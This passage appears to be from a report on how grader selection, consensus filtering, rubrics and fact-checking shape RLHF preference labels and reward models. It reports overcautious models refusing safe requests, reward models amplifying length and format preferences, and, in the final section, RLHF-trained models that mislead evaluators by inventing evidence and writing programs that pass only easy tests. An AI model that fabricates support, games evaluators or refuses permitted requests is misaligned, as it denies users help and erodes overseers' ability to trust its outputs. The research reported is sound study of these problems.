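The case for filtering is that it improved the reward model, which scored 93.7 on RewardBench when trained on filtered data. Putting the pairs with wide spreads back lowered the score to 92.7, and using all the verdicts instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. But RewardBench designates one answer in every pair as better and scores models on picking it, so a model gets no credit for recognizing that people are divided on a pair.

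Filtering also can't remove a bias that most graders share. HelpSteer2-Preference's graders preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may tend to favor the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

### Who does the grading

HelpSteer3's graders differed in how strongly they expressed their preferences. Those hired by Scale AI most often called one answer "better", while Translated's graders tended to rate the two answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its graders, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgments. They also suggest that Translated's graders may have seen easier prompts, for which the two answers differed less in quality.

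Comparing all the parts of the two datasets makes either explanation look incomplete. A larger spread in the table means stronger preferences:

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, scientific | Scale AI | WildChat | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, coding | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 1.70 |
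| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 1.72 |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real chatbot conversations, and ShareGPT's are older. Scale AI also supplied the graders for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose verdicts were about as hedged as Translated's, so the vendor can't fully explain the difference in hedging unless Scale AI changed its grader training between the two projects. The age of the prompts can't fully explain it either, because the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT and drew firm verdicts. Coding questions may just be harder. Having both vendors grade the same pairs would settle the question.

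If vendors differ in this way, the difference affects training. Where a developer multiplies penalties by preference strength, data from graders who give strong ratings counts for more than data from cautious graders. When cautious graders disagree, their average ratings also tend to round to zero, which removes those pairs from the training data.

The choice of graders can also change which response wins. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. A developer that hired only one group would have seen no disagreement on them.

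Both groups' labels produced the same ranking when Jha used them to rank six language models, so the differences largely canceled out. They might not cancel out for a reward model, which learns from individual pairs, but Jha did not test that.

### Keeping only pairs that pass a check

Developers can also filter by comparing two methods of grading. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which they built to test reward models. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task. A language model then scored answers against the rubric from 0 to 100, except on a few tasks where a simple formula was enough. When the task was to predict a prison sentence, for example, an answer lost one point for each month of error.

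The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, with the higher-scoring one in the top half. One of five law students then read each pair and chose the better answer. The students used the rubric as the main standard but could override it for a serious professional error when the answers were otherwise close. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the student agreed with the automatic scores. In a double-blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another about 79% of the time.

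Pairs chosen this way probably have a fairly clear winner. But the procedure also discards the pairs where a trained person preferred the lower-scoring answer, which are the best evidence that a rubric is faulty. The human check was also not always independent, because Huang and colleagues showed the students the automatic scorer's reasoning for long writing tasks. Agreement between people was 96% on those tasks and 65% on legal analysis. If the people doing the recheck saw the same reasoning, it may have led them to the same verdict, though the samples are too small to be sure.

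Some teams check the rubric itself. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students dropped 23% of samples because the written criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because graders could not agree on a winner.

### What filtering loses

NVIDIA's original release of the HelpSteer2 ratings left out examples on which graders disagreed strongly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored these examples and studied why the graders had disagreed. Graders favored different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where every preference was slight.

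The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. In HelpSteer2, 44% of the disagreements involved length, 32% format, 24% errors in the answers, 22% ambiguous prompts and 22% matters of taste. In a typical MultiPref case, the prompt is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer runs to 356 words and the other to 53. People could easily differ over which is better. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, so the percentages are rough. But a filter meant to catch careless grading would apparently remove many pairs on which careful people want different things.

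The usual training methods can't represent a split among graders, even when the disputed pairs are put back. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings and tested it on new pairs. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between answers when graders had agreed on the winner, and a gap nearly as large, 1.34, when they had strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual rating did not make such a model any better at detecting pairs that divided graders.

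They then trained reward models that predict a range of likely scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range means people are likely to disagree about the answer. On HelpSteer2, one of these models picked the preferred answer 68.4% of the time, about the same as an ordinary reward model. It was better at distinguishing pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and the ordinary models scored slightly below that. Another version reached 0.65, which is still far from reliable, and was a little less accurate at picking the preferred answer.

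A simpler approach is to record the graders' disagreement in the label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts individual graders' votes in HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref and uses each answer's share of the votes as the training target. If three of five graders prefer answer A, its target is 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits that target best when it scores A about 0.4 higher than the other answer. An ordinary label for A sets the target at 1, so training keeps widening the gap. The drawback of counting votes is that "much better" counts no more than "slightly better".

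It is less clear whether keeping disagreement produces better language models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on them, handling disagreement in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output by about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Some of this benefit may have come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers to learn from. Raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers, so a version that required full consensus would have had about 260 examples.

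Discarded pairs can also be useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that relabeling pairs an earlier filter had removed improved its reward models, although its developers could not explain why.

A more basic objection is that any label with a single winner hides the fact that both answers may be good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to locally sensitive questions as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each question. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the 107 questions, a majority accepted at least two answers.

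That number reflects a fairly lenient standard at least as much as any cultural divide. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The objection doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because training lowers the losing answer's score in the same way whether that answer was wrong or acceptable to most people.

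## How rules on format, length and tone shape the labels

Suppose a finished language model turns almost everything it writes into a bulleted list. A rubric that told graders to reward good formatting is an obvious suspect, but there are other possible causes:

- The graders may like lists and would have picked them without any rule.
- Stronger models may have written more of the lists, so those answers won for other reasons.
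- The graders may have favored lists only slightly, and later training may have exaggerated this.

Rewriting the rubric helps only if the rubric caused the problem. The cleanest test would be to give the same pairs of answers to two groups of graders, one with the rule and one without. Röttger and colleagues did this for hate speech, but research on length, format and tone has mostly used less direct methods.

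### NVIDIA's rules on length and format

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines contain several rules that affect length, and they don't all favor the same kind of answer:

| Rule | Place in the priority order | Answer it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| An incomplete answer counts as less correct | Second of four | Longer |
| Better formatting wins, even if the user asked for none | Third | Usually longer |
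| An explanation or introduction that adds clarity is a strength | Fourth | Longer |
| Needless length and irrelevant detail are faults | Fourth | Shorter |
| If the answers tie on everything else, the shorter one wins | Tie-break | Shorter |

The rules that favor length mostly rank above those that favor brevity, so a grader who follows the ranking will often choose the longer answer when the rules conflict.

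The rules on preference strength add to this, because a major difference in formatting can count three times as much in training as a win on the tie-break. Many tie-break wins probably never reach training, because graders are more likely to disagree when two answers are that close, and the consensus filter drops pairs they disagree on.

Under the guidelines, the vendor's software should also render markdown, the simple code that models use for headings, lists and bold text. Graders therefore judge the finished layout instead of the raw symbols. That makes sense if users see the same layout, but the layout does little for someone who listens to the answer.

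The guidelines illustrate "slightly better" with two answers to a question about photosynthesis and light intensity. One answer has about 250 words, with numbered stages and separate points on low and high light. The other has about 120 words in plain paragraphs. Wang and colleagues explain that the longer answer is slightly better because, although both are correct, it has better style and formatting and adds facts.

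This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rules. If the extra facts matter, the shorter answer is less complete and therefore less correct, but the rules allow "slightly better" only when both answers are equally correct. Otherwise, much of the extra text is padding, which the rules penalize. The shorter answer also notes that carbon dioxide and temperature can limit the effect of stronger light, a relevant point that the longer one omits.

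A grader could easily conclude from this example that long, well-formatted answers should win. In another published example, about renewable energy, the winning answer again gets credit for additional information. None of the published examples favors an answer for being short, though the full guidelines contain more examples.

### How a small preference for length grows

A reward model can favor length much more strongly than its training labels do. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Long Way to Go* using WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the comparisons. But when a reward model trained on these labels scored sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72.

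The researchers then looked at which training pairs the reward model had learned. On most pairs, it never became confident about which answer the graders had chosen. Where it was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, so it was badly wrong when the graders had chosen the shorter one. A likely reason is that length is much easier to detect than accuracy or relevance. The reward model matched the graders' choice only 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer.

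Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain came from better scores at the same length. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after. When the researchers kept the language model closer to its starting point, the share was still only 15%.

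Even a perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent this kind of growth. The usual training method maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the exact solution is:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

If graders pick the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap in score is ln(0.557 / 0.443), or about 0.23. Singhal and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient (λ) of 0.04. With that value, if the starting model were equally likely to give either answer, the exact solution to the training objective would favor the longer one by about 300 to 1. Real training stops well short of that solution, and length is never the only difference between two answers. Still, maximizing the score does not preserve the 44% share of comparisons in which graders preferred the shorter answer.

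The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while the model trained on human labels beat it in 58%. The judges were language models, which may favor longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length seems to have improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

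Another test removed the imbalance from the labels. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The results varied by dataset:

- On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
- On answers from the Stack Exchange websites, where users' upvotes decided the winner, the correlation disappeared and accuracy was still 61.9%.
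- On a dataset with automatically generated labels, the correlation remained at 0.62 even after balancing.

The last result means a reward model can favor longer answers even when they don't win more often overall. The Stack Exchange result is more encouraging. A language model trained with the balanced data wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to the standard version's answers 57% of the time.

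These experiments separate the labels from the effects of training on them, but they can't show why longer answers won 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. The graders may have liked length itself, or the longer answers may have contained more of the information requested.

NVIDIA's results also suggest that the training method matters. Wang and colleagues started from the same language model each time and measured the average length of its answers after training:

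| Training method | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1,729 |
| DPO, directly on the labels | 1,502 |
| PPO, using a reward model | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, using the same reward model | 2,200 |

Answers became 13% shorter under DPO, which trains the model directly on the labels, and 27% longer under REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The graders' preferences alone can't explain both changes. The comparison is imperfect because the reward model used with REINFORCE had also learned from the helpfulness ratings. DPO may also have pulled the model toward the length of the answers in the dataset, which averaged 1,483 characters.

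Longer answers are not necessarily worse. Wang and colleagues argue that REINFORCE's extra text is meaningful, because the model's score on a test that corrects for length rose from 38.1 to 57.6. They also asked each model how many times r appears in "strawberry". The starting model and the versions trained with DPO and PPO each answered "two" in one sentence. The REINFORCE version opened with a pun, listed all ten letters and correctly answered "three". The extra length probably helped it get the answer right.

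### Lists, bold text and jargon

Format is also easy to detect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which combines HelpSteer2 with several other datasets. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair structured as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one that used jargon.

These figures can't be attributed to a single rubric. HelpSteer2's graders worked under NVIDIA's rules, other parts of the collection had different instructions, and language models supplied some of the labels. The structured answers may also have been better in other ways.

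To address that last problem, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed, such as structure, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of reward models trained on the Skywork collection.

The reward models and the people disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in structure. The models picked the structured version about 90% of the time, so people must usually have picked it too. The preference for lists in the labels is therefore probably at least partly people's own taste, and a rule on formatting would reinforce it.

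For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The labels favored jargon only slightly, so this looks more like the reward models amplifying a weak preference. But some of the rewritten answers were extreme. One turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Graders rarely see answers like that, so the reward models may have had few similar examples to learn from.

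Very few labels can create a preference for a format. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took about 72,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4, deleted every pair that contained a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested the model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list. The model showed almost no preference, picking the list 51% of the time.

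They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, at most about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of pairs in which bold text won raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

The experiment isolates the effect of training because the researchers chose the labels themselves and gave both responses in each added pair the same content. This also makes it an extreme case. In ordinary preference data, a well-formatted winner usually differs from the loser in content too, so each pair does less to train the reward model to favor the format.

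Zhang and colleagues also used the biased reward models to train language models. Lists and bold text became more common in the models' answers, especially with methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers. One such method produced about as much bias after 20,000 prompts as a single round of DPO did after 60,000. A model can add bold text much more easily than it can improve accuracy, so more rounds of training give it more chances to exploit the preference.

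Some evidence suggests that detailed criteria can restrain such preferences, although it comes from grading by GPT-4, not people. In a dataset where GPT-4 gave general preferences, the winning answers were on average 36% longer than the losing ones. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, they were only 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the criteria drew attention away from format. This is plausible, but the two datasets also contained different answers, and people might not respond to criteria as GPT-4 did.

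### Overused words

Many readers have noticed that chatbots overuse words such as "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether graders' taste could be responsible. They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, one before and one after training on instructions and preferences. Both versions completed nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the later version used it 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

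The researchers then had the later version write many abstracts from the same notes. They selected 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length, in which one had many of the favored words and the other had few. They left out the most notorious words, including "delve", because readers might recognize and dislike them.

Researchers recruited 400 people online, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that technology companies often use. After removing careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. The version with more of the favored words won 52.4% of the time. No rubric could have produced this result, because the instructions asked only which version people preferred overall.

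This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Juzek and Ward's main test gives a clearly significant result, but it treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in total. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

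The experiment also doesn't explain the rise of "nuanced", the word whose use grew most. In pairs where the version with more favored words included "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, versus 54.5% in other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data and suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. If real graders dislike it too, their taste can't be the reason the model uses it so much.

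A small preference could still have large effects once training amplifies it, as happens with length. Juzek and Ward suggest that graders who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. Skimming was a real risk in their own study, where they had to exclude 187 of the 400 recruits, most for failing two checks hidden in the text that told them which button to click.

A rubric might make this worse or better. Graders who have to score correctness in an unfamiliar field might rely on polished vocabulary, while a rule against inflated language might make them less likely to favor it. Juzek and Ward's experiment doesn't show which happens, because none of its participants had a rubric.

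### The tone of refusals

The tone of refusals provides better evidence that a written rule can shape a model's behavior. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI collected ratings of answers to unsafe requests. They write that when instructions are vague, graders have to rely on their own views, and the model may become too cautious or start lecturing users. In one experiment, some graders favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is not useful to most people outside the US.

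This problem probably came from the graders' assumptions filling a gap in the rules. OpenAI's more detailed instructions leave much less room for that. A simplified version of the rule for requests that the model should refuse is:

- Give a 7 to a short apology with a statement that the model can't help.
- Take off a point for each fault, such as judgmental language.
- Give a 1 to any answer that contains forbidden content.

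When a request involves self-harm, the model should still refuse to describe methods, but it should also acknowledge the user's emotional state. Rewarding the shortest refusal in every case would therefore produce the wrong tone for the people who most need a careful answer.

Graders who had worked under similar instructions for months rated four answers to each request from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. OpenAI first trained a medium-sized model to imitate the ideal answers and then used the ratings for reinforcement learning. A language model checked how often its refusals had exactly the right style:

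| Training | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0% |
| Older safety data added | 0% |
| New ideal answers added, before reinforcement learning | 53.9% |
| New ideal answers and ratings added, after reinforcement learning | 93.8% |

The ideal answers account for a large part of the change, but the style became much more consistent after reinforcement learning. Graders probably wouldn't have agreed on this style by taste alone. The older data also differed in other ways, and the test measured compliance with the new rules, so the comparison doesn't show the exact effect of changing the instructions or whether users preferred the new refusals.

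The mix of answers also led OpenAI's first model trained on the project's new ratings to refuse every safe request in its test set. Too few safe requests in the training data had a low-rated refusal among their four answers. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, so the reward model learned that refusing was generally good.

This could have happened even if every rating followed the rubric. The instructions asked graders to collect varied answers but did not say how many safe requests needed a bad refusal. The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, so a check of the whole dataset might have missed the imbalance.

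Mu and colleagues corrected the data for safe requests by replacing one of the weaker answers to each with a refusal. They then trained a new model, the one in the table. Human evaluators found that a larger model trained on the corrected data still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness data.

### What graders' written reasons can establish

Graders' explanations of their choices might show whether style influenced those choices. Wang and colleagues examined 6,618 explanations from HelpSteer2-Preference, using a language model to check whether each one discussed qualities such as informativeness, politeness and humor. About 90.1% discussed qualities close to the rubric's axes, and only 5.9% discussed style. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidance had kept graders focused on substance.

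The result depends heavily on what counts as style. The style category covers traits such as being friendly, engaging, funny or persuasive. Being "well written", "structured" or "concise" counts as close to the rubric, and these qualities appeared in 38.0%, 13.5% and 19.7% of the explanations. The photosynthesis explanation, which gives "style and formatting" as the reason for preferring one answer, would probably fall into the rubric category rather than the style one.

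The researchers used one explanation per pair, from a grader whose verdict matched the final label, and left out explanations that did not clearly state a preference. This is a sensible way to prepare training data, but it excludes explanations from many of the graders who disagreed or were unsure, and their reasons might have been different.

A more basic problem is that graders knew which reasons the company considered good. They had read a long document about correctness and clarity and had just scored both answers on those qualities. A grader who picked an answer because it looked attractive would naturally explain the choice in the same terms. The explanation may be sincere, because a neat layout can make an answer seem more informative.

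People can also give reasons for choices they didn't make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 online participants compared pairs of model answers and picked the better one in each pair. The researchers secretly swapped the answers four times per participant, so that the rejected answer appeared to be the chosen one. Thirty-nine participants reported none of the swaps.

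When explaining their choice, some participants praised the answer they had actually rejected, which means their stated reasons could not have caused the choice. Others gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they apparently remembered something about it without noticing the swap. Some gave only vague praise, and a few may have noticed the swap and said nothing.

NVIDIA's graders might do better, since they had detailed instructions and had to study both answers to score them. But graders can also use a rubric's terms to defend either answer. In the photosynthesis example, a grader could justify the long answer as more complete and better formatted, or the short one as clearer and free of padding, and both explanations would follow the rubric.

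## How fact-checking rules shape the labels

Careful graders are less likely to disagree about a fact, such as the year a war ended, than about whether a list reads better than a paragraph. But they can penalize only the errors they find, and finding them takes time. In practice, a rule on correctness rewards answers that look correct to a person working at a certain speed. OpenAI ran into this problem in one of its first attempts to train a language model on human preferences.

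### The summarizers that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Contractors read each text and picked the best of four summaries. Under their instructions, which were only a few lines long, a good summary was useful, made sense on its own and accurately stated the important points, while a bad one included information that was not in the text.

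After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying kept its summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. Nobody had told the graders to penalize copying, so it may have been the easiest way to satisfy the rule.

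That doesn't explain why graders preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Even a program that copied the first three sentences of every text beat the human summaries by similar margins. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that graders took a shortcut by checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is much quicker than working out whether a paraphrase is faithful to it. The researchers were feeding labels into training as they arrived, which made quality control difficult, and they did not catch this in time.

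Part of the preference may instead come from how the researchers shortened the texts. They cut each one to about 500 tokens, but people had written the human summaries with the full text in mind. Some of these probably mentioned things from the missing part, and a grader who followed the rule strictly would have marked those summaries down.

Ziegler and colleagues thought a less ambiguous task might help, such as asking graders to describe what is wrong with a summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that each has found a real one.

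### Checking claims against cited sources

A later OpenAI project broke the judgment into smaller parts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages to support its answers. Graders judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether it was true, which the researchers considered too difficult and subjective. Singhal and colleagues later used the resulting labels in their experiments on length.

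The full procedure was laborious. For each answer, the grader rated how trustworthy its sources were, then marked how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was to the question. The grader then compared the two answers on several points, including unsupported information and coherence, and finally on overall usefulness. The suggested priority order put unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question.

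Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the graders' final verdicts, merging "much better" with "better", so the checks could affect a label only by influencing the verdict. For most of the project, graders could skip everything except that verdict in 90% of tasks. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy at predicting graders' preferences. The ratings might still have been useful for making answers more truthful, which that accuracy figure did not measure.

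A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours. The graders were mostly graduates, and OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had one less reason to rush. Two graders agreed 73% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. This is close to the 72.6% for InstructGPT's graders, who had no such procedure. Because the tasks were different, the procedure may still have helped, but these figures are not evidence that it did.

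A source can also support a false claim. The model chooses its own references, so training rewards it for finding passages that graders will accept, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT answered that thought alone can make a wish come true, and quoted an unreliable source. Most of its other false statements were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, and the researchers found that graders had trouble spotting the subtle ones. The 2019 graders had apparently avoided checking whether paraphrases were faithful.

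### What NVIDIA's correctness rule requires

Graders of ordinary chatbot answers usually have no list of references to check. In the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, Wang and colleagues tell graders to prefer accurate, complete answers and to search the web when unsure. The guidelines also favor answers that challenge a false premise in the question, and answers that express uncertainty when the question has no definite answer.

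These instructions are sensible, but nearly all of them depend on what the grader already knows or suspects. A grader who is wrongly sure of a claim has no reason to search, and one who doesn't know what the answer should have included won't notice an omission. A grader who shares the user's misconception will see the model's pushback as a mistake. Graders also need to know whether a question is really open, or they may reward a model for hedging about something well established, as may have happened with InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin.

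A single rule in the HelpSteer3 guidelines can require a lot of knowledge. In one example, an answer states that Spain has won soccer's European Championship three times. Wang and colleagues tell graders to lower its correctness score because Spain won a fourth title in July 2024. If the answer instead gives the count "as of July 2021", it keeps its score. This teaches a model to put a date on what it knows, but only if the grader knows about the fourth title or looks it up.

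HelpSteer3 also moved false premises from correctness to coherence and clarity, where graders tick a checkbox if a response fails to address one. A grader could therefore record a serious factual problem as a writing problem.

Graders also have more claims than they can check. An average HelpSteer3 answer has about 1,700 characters, or just under 300 words. If each of the two answers makes 15 checkable claims, a grader who spent 10 minutes only checking facts would have 20 seconds per claim. Real graders also have to read the answers and fill in the form, so they can look up only a few claims. They will naturally choose the ones that sound doubtful, and may never check an error that sounds right.

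### How a missed error wins

Suppose a user asks who discovered penicillin and who turned it into a drug. Answer A is that Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928 and scientists at Oxford later made it into a drug, with a caveat about not being sure of all their names. Answer B is that Fleming discovered it in 1928, purified it himself and was mass-producing it by 1935. B is wrong about everything after the discovery. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford purified it, and mass production began in the 1940s.

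HelpSteer3 has a single score for correctness and completeness. Under its descriptions of each score, two graders could reasonably rate the answers like this:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader who looks up the history | 4 (accurate, small omission) | 2 (mostly wrong) |
| Grader who does not | 4 (accurate, small omission) | 5 (correct and complete) |

The second grader followed the scale properly, given what they believe. Under HelpSteer2-Preference's rules, they couldn't choose "slightly better", because an incomplete answer counts as less correct. The wrong answer would therefore be rated at least "better", and that preference would count double in NVIDIA's best training method.

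The combined score gives a model an incentive to fill gaps with guesses. In the example, B's false claims gain it one point over A if the grader misses them and cost it two if the grader catches them. If d is the chance that the grader catches them, the average effect is:

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 2 = 1 − 3d

This is positive whenever d is less than one third, which means that a false but complete answer on average beats one that honestly leaves a gap. Separate scores for correctness and completeness would let the developer see that B won partly on coverage and give coverage less weight, though they would not help the grader find the error.

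### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) provide some evidence of how often graders catch false claims in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive.

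Crowdworkers then checked pairs of answers for seven kinds of error, including factual ones, which they were asked to look up on Wikipedia or Google. The pay was 60 pence a pair, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies that a pair took under three minutes. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported factual errors in these shares of answers:

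| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' percentages are less precise than they look, because they seem to come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style. At that size, 24.6% is about 14 answers, and the differences between styles in that column could be chance. The researchers also knew what result they hoped to find. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to sampling chance.

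The crowdworkers' figures also understate how many errors individuals noticed. Hosking and colleagues combined about four judgments of each answer by taking the most common one, so an error that only one person spotted was not counted. If people worked independently and flagged only real errors, the table implies that each person caught about 30% of the errors in ordinary answers and 18% in assertive ones. Both rates are below the one-third threshold in the penicillin example.

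Adding graders does not solve this if the majority decides. Suppose five people grade a pair and each has an 18% chance of catching a confident error. At least one will catch it 63% of the time, but at least three will miss it 96% of the time. NVIDIA's consensus filter would then treat the verdict of the grader who looked up the claim as an outlier and discard it.

Crowdworkers also reported factual errors that weren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but should be no less factual than any other, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge relevance and factuality separately. They still marked these answers down for factual errors, presumably because the answers already seemed bad.

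Using graders with more expertise is an obvious remedy. The researchers reported factual errors in nearly five times as many ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did. They were not specialists in the subjects, so the difference probably came more from care and time than from knowledge. The checking took so much work that they covered only 300 of the 1,500 answers.

NVIDIA hired specialists for HelpSteer3's scientific and coding tasks. After filtering, the weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for coding, compared with 0.896 for general tasks, but kappa after filtering is a poor measure of grading quality. To find out whether the specialists caught more errors, researchers would have to check their labels against known answers.

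### More convincing but no more correct

Missed errors matter more once a model trains on the labels, because it can learn which errors people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

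The researchers tested each model before and after reinforcement learning. To judge whether the answers were correct, they hired 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

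For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on human judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and another on judgments from an earlier study of the same kind of task. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

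| Training signal | Answers approved | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier study | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin.

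The trained reading models made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. One model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

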